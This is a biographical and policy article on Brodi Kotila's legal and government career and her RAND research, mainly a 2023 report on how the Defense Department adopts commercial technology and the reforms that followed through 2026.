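# Brodi Kotila: legal training, government career and research at RAND

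## Education and government posts before RAND

Brodi Kotila is an American lawyer and political scientist who held federal posts under President Barack Obama and then joined the research organisation RAND, where she is a senior political scientist. She worked at the Department of Defense (DoD), which recent RAND reports call the Department of War, at the White House, and at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Most of these jobs dealt with how the military handles sexual assault, who may serve and in which roles, and what support veterans and military families get. Her last federal post, at DHS, was broader and involved more management.

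RAND is a nonprofit that does much of its work for the federal government. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, its president, Jason Matheny (2023), told a Senate committee that RAND had supported US national security with research for 75 years and managed four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), three for the Department of Defense and one for the Department of Homeland Security. A government agency pays for an FFRDC, and an outside organization runs it. Agencies set up these centers to meet long-term research needs that their own staff or ordinary contractors couldn't meet as well. Federal purchasing rules give the centers more access to government plans and data than a normal supplier gets, and in exchange impose strict conflict-of-interest requirements. Kotila spent most of her government career in the two departments that sponsored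 RAND's centers in 2023.

### Education and Navy Reserve service

The fullest account of her career is *Dr. Brodi Kotila*, an undated speaker biography from the Institute for Defense and Government Advancement (IDGA), a conference organiser. Speakers or their employers usually supply such biographies, so it is good evidence for her job titles but weaker evidence for how much she personally did in each job.

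Kotila earned a BA in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, a JD at Yale Law School, and a PhD in political science and a master's degree at Harvard. The JD is the professional degree for American lawyers, normally a three-year course taken after a first degree. The biography doesn't give the years of her degrees or the subject of her dissertation, so it is unclear whether her academic research was related to the military questions she later worked on. She has also been a member of the Massachusetts bar. Lawyers in federal service can generally work anywhere in the country with a licence from one state, so she could advise the Pentagon with her Massachusetts licence.

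She also served as an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve, the mostly part-time force that backs up the active Navy. Intelligence officers assess foreign forces and threats for commanders. The dates of her service are not published. The IDGA biography lists her other jobs from most recent to earliest and puts this one last, which suggests that it began before 2011. But reservists usually also hold civilian jobs, so her service may have overlapped with some of the jobs described below.

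### Special counsel at the Pentagon, 2011–2014

From 2011 to 2014 Kotila was special counsel to the DoD General Counsel. In this role, a special counsel is a lawyer who advises the General Counsel on selected issues, not an independent prosecutor appointed by the Justice Department for politically sensitive cases. The General Counsel is DoD's chief legal officer by statute, according to the DoD Office of General Counsel, and has ranked roughly level with an assistant secretary since 1953.

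After the 2012 election, the federal printing office published the government's official list of posts open to political appointment, which shows how the office was staffed in her time (GPO, 2012). Jeh Johnson was General Counsel and Robert Taylor was his principal deputy. Below them were deputies for fields including acquisition, legislation, international affairs, and personnel and health policy. The office's entry does not include the name Kotila, but it does list an attorney-adviser named Brodi Kemp. This may be the same person under another surname, but no source confirms it.

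According to IDGA, Kotila advised the General Counsel and the Secretary of Defense on issues that included sexual assault in the military, the repeal of "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" and the role of women in the services. Policy on all three was changing quickly in those years. She is recorded only as an adviser, so none of the decisions below can be attributed to her.

The main legal dispute over sexual assault was about commanders' power over criminal cases. The armed forces have their own criminal law, the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ). At the time, it let a senior officer in the accused person's chain of command, usually not a lawyer, decide whether a case went to court-martial. After a conviction, that officer could also reduce the sentence or throw out the verdict. Critics in Congress, notably Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, wanted military prosecutors to decide which cases went to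 trial. They argued that victims would not come forward if the decision lay with an officer who might know the accused or whose record might suffer from a scandal. Military leaders answered that commanders responsible for discipline need the power to enforce it, and that taking the power away would make them less answerable for what happened in their units.

Kotila's office was closely involved in this. In March 2013 Taylor, by then acting General Counsel, told a Senate subcommittee that changes to the law were coming. The Pentagon's news story on the hearing, *DOD Examines UCMJ Changes to Combat Sexual Assaults* (2013), described the office as working with the services' military lawyers. That December Congress took away most of commanders' power to overturn verdicts in serious cases but let them keep the decision to prosecute.

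The critics got the larger change a decade later. Since December 28, 2023, according to the U.S. Army, independent military lawyers called special trial counsel have had exclusive authority to decide whether a case involves one of 13 "covered offenses" and can make a binding decision to send it to trial. The Department of Defense's *Sexual Assault Now Tried Outside Military Chain of Command* explains that the heads of the new offices are generals and admirals who report directly to the civilian secretaries of the military departments. Kotila had left government years earlier, while the question before the General Counsel in 2013 was still open.

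"Don't Ask, Don't Tell" was the popular name for a 1993 policy that let gay, lesbian and bisexual people serve in the military only if they hid their orientation. Commanders were not supposed to ask, but the law required the services to discharge people who said openly that they were gay. Congress voted for repeal in December 2010, and the old law ended on September 20, 2011, 60 days after the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certified that the military was ready.

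That left lawyers with much to do. The services had to rewrite regulations, train their members and decide how people they had discharged under the old law could apply to return. Extending benefits to same-sex partners was harder because the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 defined marriage for federal purposes as the union of a man and a woman. DoD could extend benefits that depended on its own rules, but not those that a statute reserved for a "spouse", such as military health insurance. The Supreme Court struck down the definition in June 2013, in *United States v. Windsor*, and that summer DoD announced that it would treat all married couples alike. IDGA describes Kotila's part as "implementation", which is too general to show which of these problems she worked on.

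The third issue was that some military jobs were closed to women. A 1994 DoD rule kept women out of units below brigade level whose main task was direct ground combat, which meant most infantry and armor units. Several servicewomen sued in 2012, arguing that the rule was unconstitutional and held back their careers. Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta rescinded the rule in January 2013 and gave the services until January 2016 to open the remaining positions or justify an exception.

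This policy choice also raised legal questions. Federal law already required the services to set the same standards for men and women in any job open to both, so each service had to work out what its combat jobs physically demanded. DoD also had to notify Congress before opening ground combat positions. The notice had to address the draft, because in 1981 the Supreme Court had upheld men-only draft registration on the ground that women could not serve in combat. Opening combat jobs to women weakened that reasoning. Ashton Carter, Panetta's deputy and later Secretary, opened every remaining job in December 2015, when Kotila was already at DHS.

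### The White House and the Army

The dates of her next two jobs are the least certain. At the White House she led policy on veterans and military families for the Domestic Policy Council, and at the Pentagon she was chief of staff to the Under Secretary of the Army. IDGA gives no years for either job, but the order of its text implies that the White House came first. If so, and if she stayed in the General Counsel's office until 2014, she held both jobs within a period of under two years before she joined DHS, which had her biography on its website by late October 2015. She may also have done the White House job on loan from DoD, a common arrangement, in which case it could overlap with the counsel post.

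The Domestic Policy Council coordinates domestic policy for the White House, much as the National Security Council does for foreign and military affairs. Kotila worked there on interagency policy development, which in practice means getting departments with separate budgets and legal powers to agree on a common plan. Veterans' policy needs a lot of this coordination because several departments share responsibility for it. DoD provides a soldier's medical care until discharge, and the Department of Veterans Affairs often does afterwards. The Department of Labor runs job programs, and the Department of Education oversees many of the colleges where veterans spend their tuition benefits. People can miss out on help when they move from one department's responsibility to another's, and the months after discharge are especially risky for mental health.

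She worked on mental health care, suicide prevention, education, training and employment. In August 2014 Obama announced executive actions on the mental health of service members and veterans, and in February 2015 he signed the Clay Hunt Suicide Prevention for American Veterans Act. Her dates at the White House are too uncertain to show whether she worked on either measure.

After coordinating work among departments, she moved to the Army, where she helped run one. The Under Secretary is the Army's second-ranking civilian. Michael Obadal, a later nominee for the post, told senators that the Under Secretary is the principal civilian deputy to the Secretary of the Army and the service's chief management officer, with primary responsibility for ensuring that the force is properly managed, trained and equipped. A chief of staff to such an official typically controls what reaches the official's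 desk and follows up on decisions.

According to IDGA, Kotila advised on policy, planning and resources, including headquarters restructuring, recruiting, retention, training, health care and family programs. The restructuring was probably uncomfortable work, because Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel had ordered a 20 percent cut in headquarters budgets in 2013 and the Army was shrinking as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down.

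### The Department of Homeland Security, 2015–2017

Kotila's last government employer was DHS, which Congress created after the September 11, 2001 attacks by merging agencies responsible for borders, immigration, transport security, disaster relief and other areas. Jeh Johnson, who was General Counsel at DoD during the first part of her time there, had become Secretary of DHS in December 2013. No biography covers whether his appointment was connected to her move.

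She worked in the Office of Policy, the headquarters office that develops policy, strategy and plans for all of DHS. The department needs a central policy office because its agencies are large, used to making their own policy and, in several cases, older than the department. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Assistant Secretary for Policy*, a job description written for incoming administrations, lists six senior officials under the head of the office: a principal deputy and the chiefs of five branches, which cover international affairs; cyber policy; border and immigration; threat prevention; and strategy, planning, analysis and risk.

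IDGA gives Kotila's title as Assistant Secretary for Strategy, Plans, Analysis and Risk, 2015–2017. Her office was the last of those branches, and official lists use "Planning" instead of "Plans" in its name. GPO's *Congressional Directory* (2014) lists her predecessor, Alan Cohn, in the post. Under Cohn the branch worked on strategy, risk models, the department's capabilities and weak points, and economic and statistical analysis. Cohn also led the first two Quadrennial Homeland Security Reviews, the broad reassessments of the department's missions that Congress requires every four years. The second came out in 2014, so Kotila's term fell between reviews.

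The dates need correcting, or at least qualifying. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *United States Government Policy and Supporting Positions* (2016) lists who held political posts on June 30, 2016. It shows the strategy post as vacant and lists Kotila one level up, as Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary for Policy, in a noncareer (political) appointment that did not require a Senate vote. She most likely ran the strategy branch first, moved up to principal deputy by mid-2016, and later gave 2015–2017 for her whole time at DHS under the earlier and more impressive-sounding title. The sources do not give the date of the change.

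The promotion, if that is what it was, mattered more than the word "deputy" suggests, because the office's top job, Assistant Secretary for Policy, was vacant on the same day. That job did require Senate confirmation. The list shows no acting head, so whether Kotila was formally in charge is unclear from it, but as principal deputy she was the natural person to run the office from day to day. That would explain why her IDGA biography credits her with managing the Office of Policy's 180 employees and budget of approximately $40 million. Those figures are for the whole office, which the head of one branch would not normally manage.

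The number of staff is uncertain. The Center for Presidential Transition describes a directorate of 250 people, not 180, and the counts may differ because they cover different years or treat unfilled positions or staff on loan differently. Either way, the office was tiny compared with the department it made policy for. The same job description lists 166,777 employees and $42.573 billion in spending for DHS in fiscal 2015, so Kotila's 180 people were about one in every 930 employees, and their budget was less than 0.1 percent of the department's spending. An office that small cannot run border checks or disaster relief, so its influence depends on the Secretary's backing and on its ability to persuade much larger agencies to agree on a common position. Kotila had done similar work bringing agencies together on veterans' policy at the White House.

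## Research, co-authors and technology work at RAND

Kotila joined RAND after she left government. No source gives the year, but it was between 2017, when her time at DHS ended, and April 2023, when RAND published a report with her as first author. IDGA's undated biography lists her as a senior political scientist, but no dated source confirms that she still holds that title.

At RAND she works for the two departments that used to employ her. According to IDGA, her subjects are strategic planning; legal, regulatory and policy analysis; risk reduction; disaster and emergency management; and military personnel and health care. Most of this continues her work in government. Legal training is useful in this research because a proposal to reform an agency often depends on whether the agency already has the power to act or needs a new law from Congress. Some of RAND's work for the two departments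 is never made public, so she has probably done more than her published reports show.

There is no record of Kotila teaching at RAND's graduate school or holding an outside advisory post. The me.sh profile page *Brodi Kotila* lists earlier teaching as a departmental teaching fellow at Harvard and a lecturer for Law Preview, a course for people about to start law school. But most of the page reads like machine-written text and refers to her as "he", so those entries need confirming.

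### A wargame on critical infrastructure

The same page also reproduces a LinkedIn post by Kotila, dated July 5 with no year. She wrote that she and two RAND colleagues, Rich Girven and Anthony Vassalo, had won the Leonard D. Schaeffer medal, which she described as RAND's highest award for mission and impact. They won it for a wargame about attacks on American critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and ports. In a wargame, people take on roles and make decisions as a scenario unfolds, while the organizers watch where plans fail or agencies hinder each other.

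In this scenario, an enemy uses cyberattacks and other means to damage US infrastructure in the weeks or months before a possible war. Kotila wrote in the post that an enemy might do this because the damage could slow the movement of troops and equipment and weaken the public's will to fight. It would also force the government to choose between civilian and military needs. If an attack knocks out power around a port, for example, hospitals need generators just when the military needs the port to load ships. Kotila wrote that the United States has never faced this situation and may not be ready to balance those needs.

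Her team first studied which systems were vulnerable, who might attack them, which agencies had the legal authority and the means to respond, and how those agencies shared information. It then brought in senior policymakers from several agencies to play the game. The subject suits her background, since DHS handles much of the domestic side of such a crisis and DoD handles the military side.

In the post announcing the medal, Kotila says the team briefed senior officials at the White House, in the intelligence agencies and across the Pentagon and the military commands, and that those officials are using the findings. She doesn't report what the players decided or name a plan that changed as a result, so the medal is better evidence of RAND's opinion of the game than of the game's effect on the government.

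### The 2023 report on commercial technology

Her main public work on technology also used games. In *Strengthening the Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), Kotila, Drezner and colleagues studied why DoD has trouble getting commercial technology into military use quickly and how it could do better. No publication on AI security, military AI or technology law appears under her name.

Kotila is the first of the report's nine authors, followed by Jeffrey Drezner, Elizabeth Bartels, Devon Hill, Quentin Hodgson, Shreya Huilgol, Shane Manuel, Michael Simpson and Jonathan Wong. No other publication lists her with any of these eight, so none of them can be called a frequent co-author. The first author usually led the project, but the order of names doesn't show who wrote which part, and the findings belong to all nine.

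The problem they studied arose from a change in who pays for research. DoD once spent so much on research and development that it could steer American technology. Private companies now account for three-quarters of US research and development, according to *The Defense Innovation Ecosystem*, a Congressional Research Service brief updated in November 2026. Commercial markets drive much of the leading work in fields like artificial intelligence, robotics and advanced materials, and China now performs more research and development than any other country. Kotila and colleagues accepted that DoD's own spending on basic research remains critically important, but argued that it is no longer enough to keep the United States ahead of China. They concluded that the military therefore has to use technology that private firms develop for other customers.

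DoD had already responded by creating offices, known in the report as defense innovation organizations, to find such technology. The best known is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Secretary of Defense set up in 2015 and which tests commercial products on military problems. The report's other examples include the Air Force's AFWERX, the Army Applications Laboratory and the National Security Innovation Network. These organizations had multiplied over two decades and worked independently of one another, often on similar needs.

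Kotila and colleagues looked at these organizations as one part of a commercial technology pipeline, which runs from a concept to equipment that troops use. The other parts are requirements (the formal statements of what the military needs), acquisition and funding. This framing is sensible because a product has to get through all of them. An innovation organization can find good companies and run successful tests every year while little of what it tests reaches a military unit.

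### How a product moves through the pipeline

Suppose a start-up that has never sold anything to the military makes a small drone for inspecting bridges, and an infantry battalion wants one to see what is behind the next hill. An innovation organization finds the start-up, pays for a version with better radio security and lets soldiers try it. This part can go fairly quickly because Congress lets DoD use prototype agreements that avoid most of the normal purchasing rules.

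Then the Army has to decide whether it needs the drone. It generally wants a formal requirement before buying thousands of them, and one may already exist. If officers wrote that requirement a few years ago with a larger aircraft in mind, it might specify three hours of flight time. The start-up's drone flies for 40 minutes, so it would not meet the requirement even if every soldier who tried it wanted to keep it.

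Even if the drone fits the requirement, an acquisition office has to take it on. The drone needs a production contract, spare parts, training and someone to manage software updates for years. The office's manager may already be responsible for a rival drone that is late and over budget. Adopting the new drone would add work and risk, and the manager would get little credit if it went well.

Funding is a separate problem because DoD starts preparing a budget roughly two years before it can spend the money. A drone that does well in a test this spring may not have its own budget line until long afterwards. A large contractor can wait, but a start-up with 30 employees and a year of cash may go bankrupt or return to commercial work such as inspecting bridges. People in the field call this gap between a successful prototype and a production order the "valley of death".

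Even with money and a contract, the drone needs security approval before it can connect to a military network. Such approvals still delay products. According to the Congressional Research Service, in August 2026 DIU announced a new unit, the Bridge Program, to deal with delays in security clearances, access to classified spaces, technology accreditation and testing.

The drone in this example can fail even if everyone involved is competent. The innovation organization has done its job once the test succeeds, and the acquisition manager is protecting an existing program. Kotila and colleagues found a similar problem across the ecosystem. The organizations did not align their priorities or activities and had no incentive to collaborate, which led to inefficiency and unnecessary cost.

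According to RAND's summary, DoD therefore needs policies that encourage and improve information sharing, coordination and collaboration between innovation organizations and the traditional acquisition side. With better information sharing, the Army could learn that the Air Force had tested the same drone model and avoid repeating the test. Coordination could let the officers writing the requirement see the drone before they settle on three hours of flight time. Incentives are probably the hardest part. The acquisition manager needs a reason to take the drone, such as extra money for adopting outside products or a performance review that rewards it.

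The authors used game play to test different ways to reform the pipeline. This is a reasonable method when a department can't run two versions of its purchasing system side by side. Players who know the system can quickly find loopholes in a new rule or show that two offices will both claim the same decision. But a game can't measure how many months a reform would save, and players with no careers or budgets at stake may cooperate more readily than they would at work. The second weakness is serious here because so much of the report's remedy depends on incentives.

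### Whether to coordinate or to build more organizations

*National Security and the Innovation Ecosystem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws a different lesson from the same history. It argues that the military's risk-averse system is good at building major weapons through steady, cautious steps, which is the wrong way to buy commercial technology. Most analysts agree that DoD should tolerate more risk, but more than a decade of trying to change its culture has brought slow progress. CSIS therefore considers it quicker to expand organizations like DIU and AFWERX or to create new ones.

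This argument is good but incomplete. A new office can hire people who are comfortable with start-ups and doesn't have to persuade thousands of acquisition staff to change their habits. Coordination can also slow decisions, because every office that must agree can delay them. Some duplication is useful. If two organizations test competing drones, the military may get a better one. The Congressional Research Service also accepts that some redundancy may be necessary.

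There is also evidence that new organizations can work. *Shining a Light on the Defense Department's Industrial Base Problems* (2024) credits them, along with new programs, with significant progress in attracting commercial companies and funding to defense, and says it is easier than ever for a company to work with DoD. A more recent example is the Office of Strategic Capital, which DoD created in December 2022 and which makes loans to companies in supply chains that matter to the military. In November 2026 it announced a conditional commitment to lend up to $450 million to Neros, an American maker of small drones, to expand its manufacturing. These loans fill a gap, because older innovation organizations mostly paid for prototypes, but a company that borrows to build a factory still needs customers for its products.

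The case for simply adding organizations is weaker when the goal is to make the military that customer. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, concluded that innovation offices had produced many contacts with technology companies but had not driven new capabilities into the major systems that make up most of the force. It blamed the department's leaders, not the offices, for failing to connect the offices to the wider acquisition system. Kotila and colleagues take a similar position. If CSET is right, ten more offices would find more good drones, but those drones would still not make it into the wider acquisition system.

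The two remedies are compatible in principle, and some advisers have wanted parts of both. The Defense Innovation Board's *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025) credited DIU and similar organizations with meaningful progress in buying technology, but found that DoD had never formalized their methods or made them repeatable. Albon (2025), in *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*, reported that the board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, also wanted DIU to have a bigger budget and more infrastructure.

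Congress took a similar course in the defense policy law for fiscal year 2024, passed about eight months after the RAND report came out. The law wrote DIU into statute and expanded its responsibilities. It required DIU to serve as the department's main link with start-ups, technology companies and venture capital, and to coordinate other DoD organizations' work on commercial technology. The coordinating role resembles what Kotila and colleagues had recommended, but no source shows that their report influenced the law.

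DoD's innovation organizations formed a joint group, the Defense Innovation Community of Entities, to coordinate their work. In February 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the group generally followed six of eight leading practices for collaboration but had not worked out how to assess its own progress. Similarly, DIU lacked a complete system for managing performance, so it had limited ability to tell whether it was meeting the department's most critical needs.

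This makes the disagreement hard to settle with data. Judging the case for expansion would require knowing how many more products reached units for each extra dollar DIU received, while the case for coordination depends on whether products that an acquisition office backed early reached units more often than the rest. DIU had not set the performance goals that would help answer either question. The available evidence suggests that the new organizations have done well at bringing companies in, and that the bigger remaining problem is handing products over to the offices that buy in quantity. That favors the RAND authors' remedy for the next stage, though it doesn't show that DoD was wrong to create the organizations.

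### The pipeline in 2026

By 2026 the ecosystem was even more crowded, with 294 entities listed in DoD's directory of innovation organizations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many exist to connect companies with the department or to speed up the adoption of commercial technology, but a list that long is itself an obstacle for a start-up with one salesperson.

The Secretary of Defense made much the same complaint in a memorandum on January 9, 2026, which described a "tangle of overlapping organizations" and a "maze of competing front doors". He told the department's chief technology officer to align the organizations around outcomes, and named six bodies, including DIU and the Office of Strategic Capital, as those that carry out the work. The military services must also write their own innovation plans. Making one official responsible for aligning the organizations goes further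 than asking independent offices to cooperate. But a defense expert cited by the Congressional Research Service found no clear goals or benchmarks in the memorandum, and thought it did not immediately address the excess of front doors.

*From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, credits DIU and more flexible contracts with helping to narrow the old gap between prototype and production. The most successful companies now face a harder step, which CNAS calls the transition from production to programming. A company may sell the military some drones this year, but officials have to decide again next year whether to buy more. The company needs a place in DoD's longer-term spending plans before it can safely hire workers and build a large factory. An innovation organization can't give it that place, because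 the services and the department's budget officials control those plans.

DoD is also reforming its joint requirements system, through which it decides what the armed forces need and which has long had a reputation for being slow and outdated. In March 2026, RAND published *Integrating Innovation into U.S. Department of War Requirements Reform* (Mignano, Consaul and colleagues, 2026), which examined how to build innovation into the new system. None of its seven authors had worked on the 2023 report, but they found some of the same problems, including redundant work and unclear handoffs between organizations. They favored more predictable funding and "separate-but-connected" governance, which would tie innovation organizations to the requirements process while letting them keep some independence.

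That idea answers part of the CSIS argument. Innovation organizations would lose the speed that made them worth creating if they had to follow every rule of the traditional system, but if they stayed entirely separate, they would keep producing prototypes that nobody has planned to buy. In the drone example, a connected organization would still run its own quick test, but the people who write requirements would already know about the test and would have agreed on what happens if the drone passes.

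GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Policy Reforms Boost Innovation Base, Report Finds* describes a report card from the Ronald Reagan Institute that found stronger policy direction but continuing trouble in turning it into technology that forces can use. Funding may be the clearest test of progress. The January 2026 memorandum requires executives who oversee groups of related programs to include an "Innovation Insertion Increment" in their budgets, which is money for quickly adding new capabilities to existing systems. An acquisition manager could use it to take on a product like the drone without waiting for a separate budget line. The requirement begins with the budget for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027.
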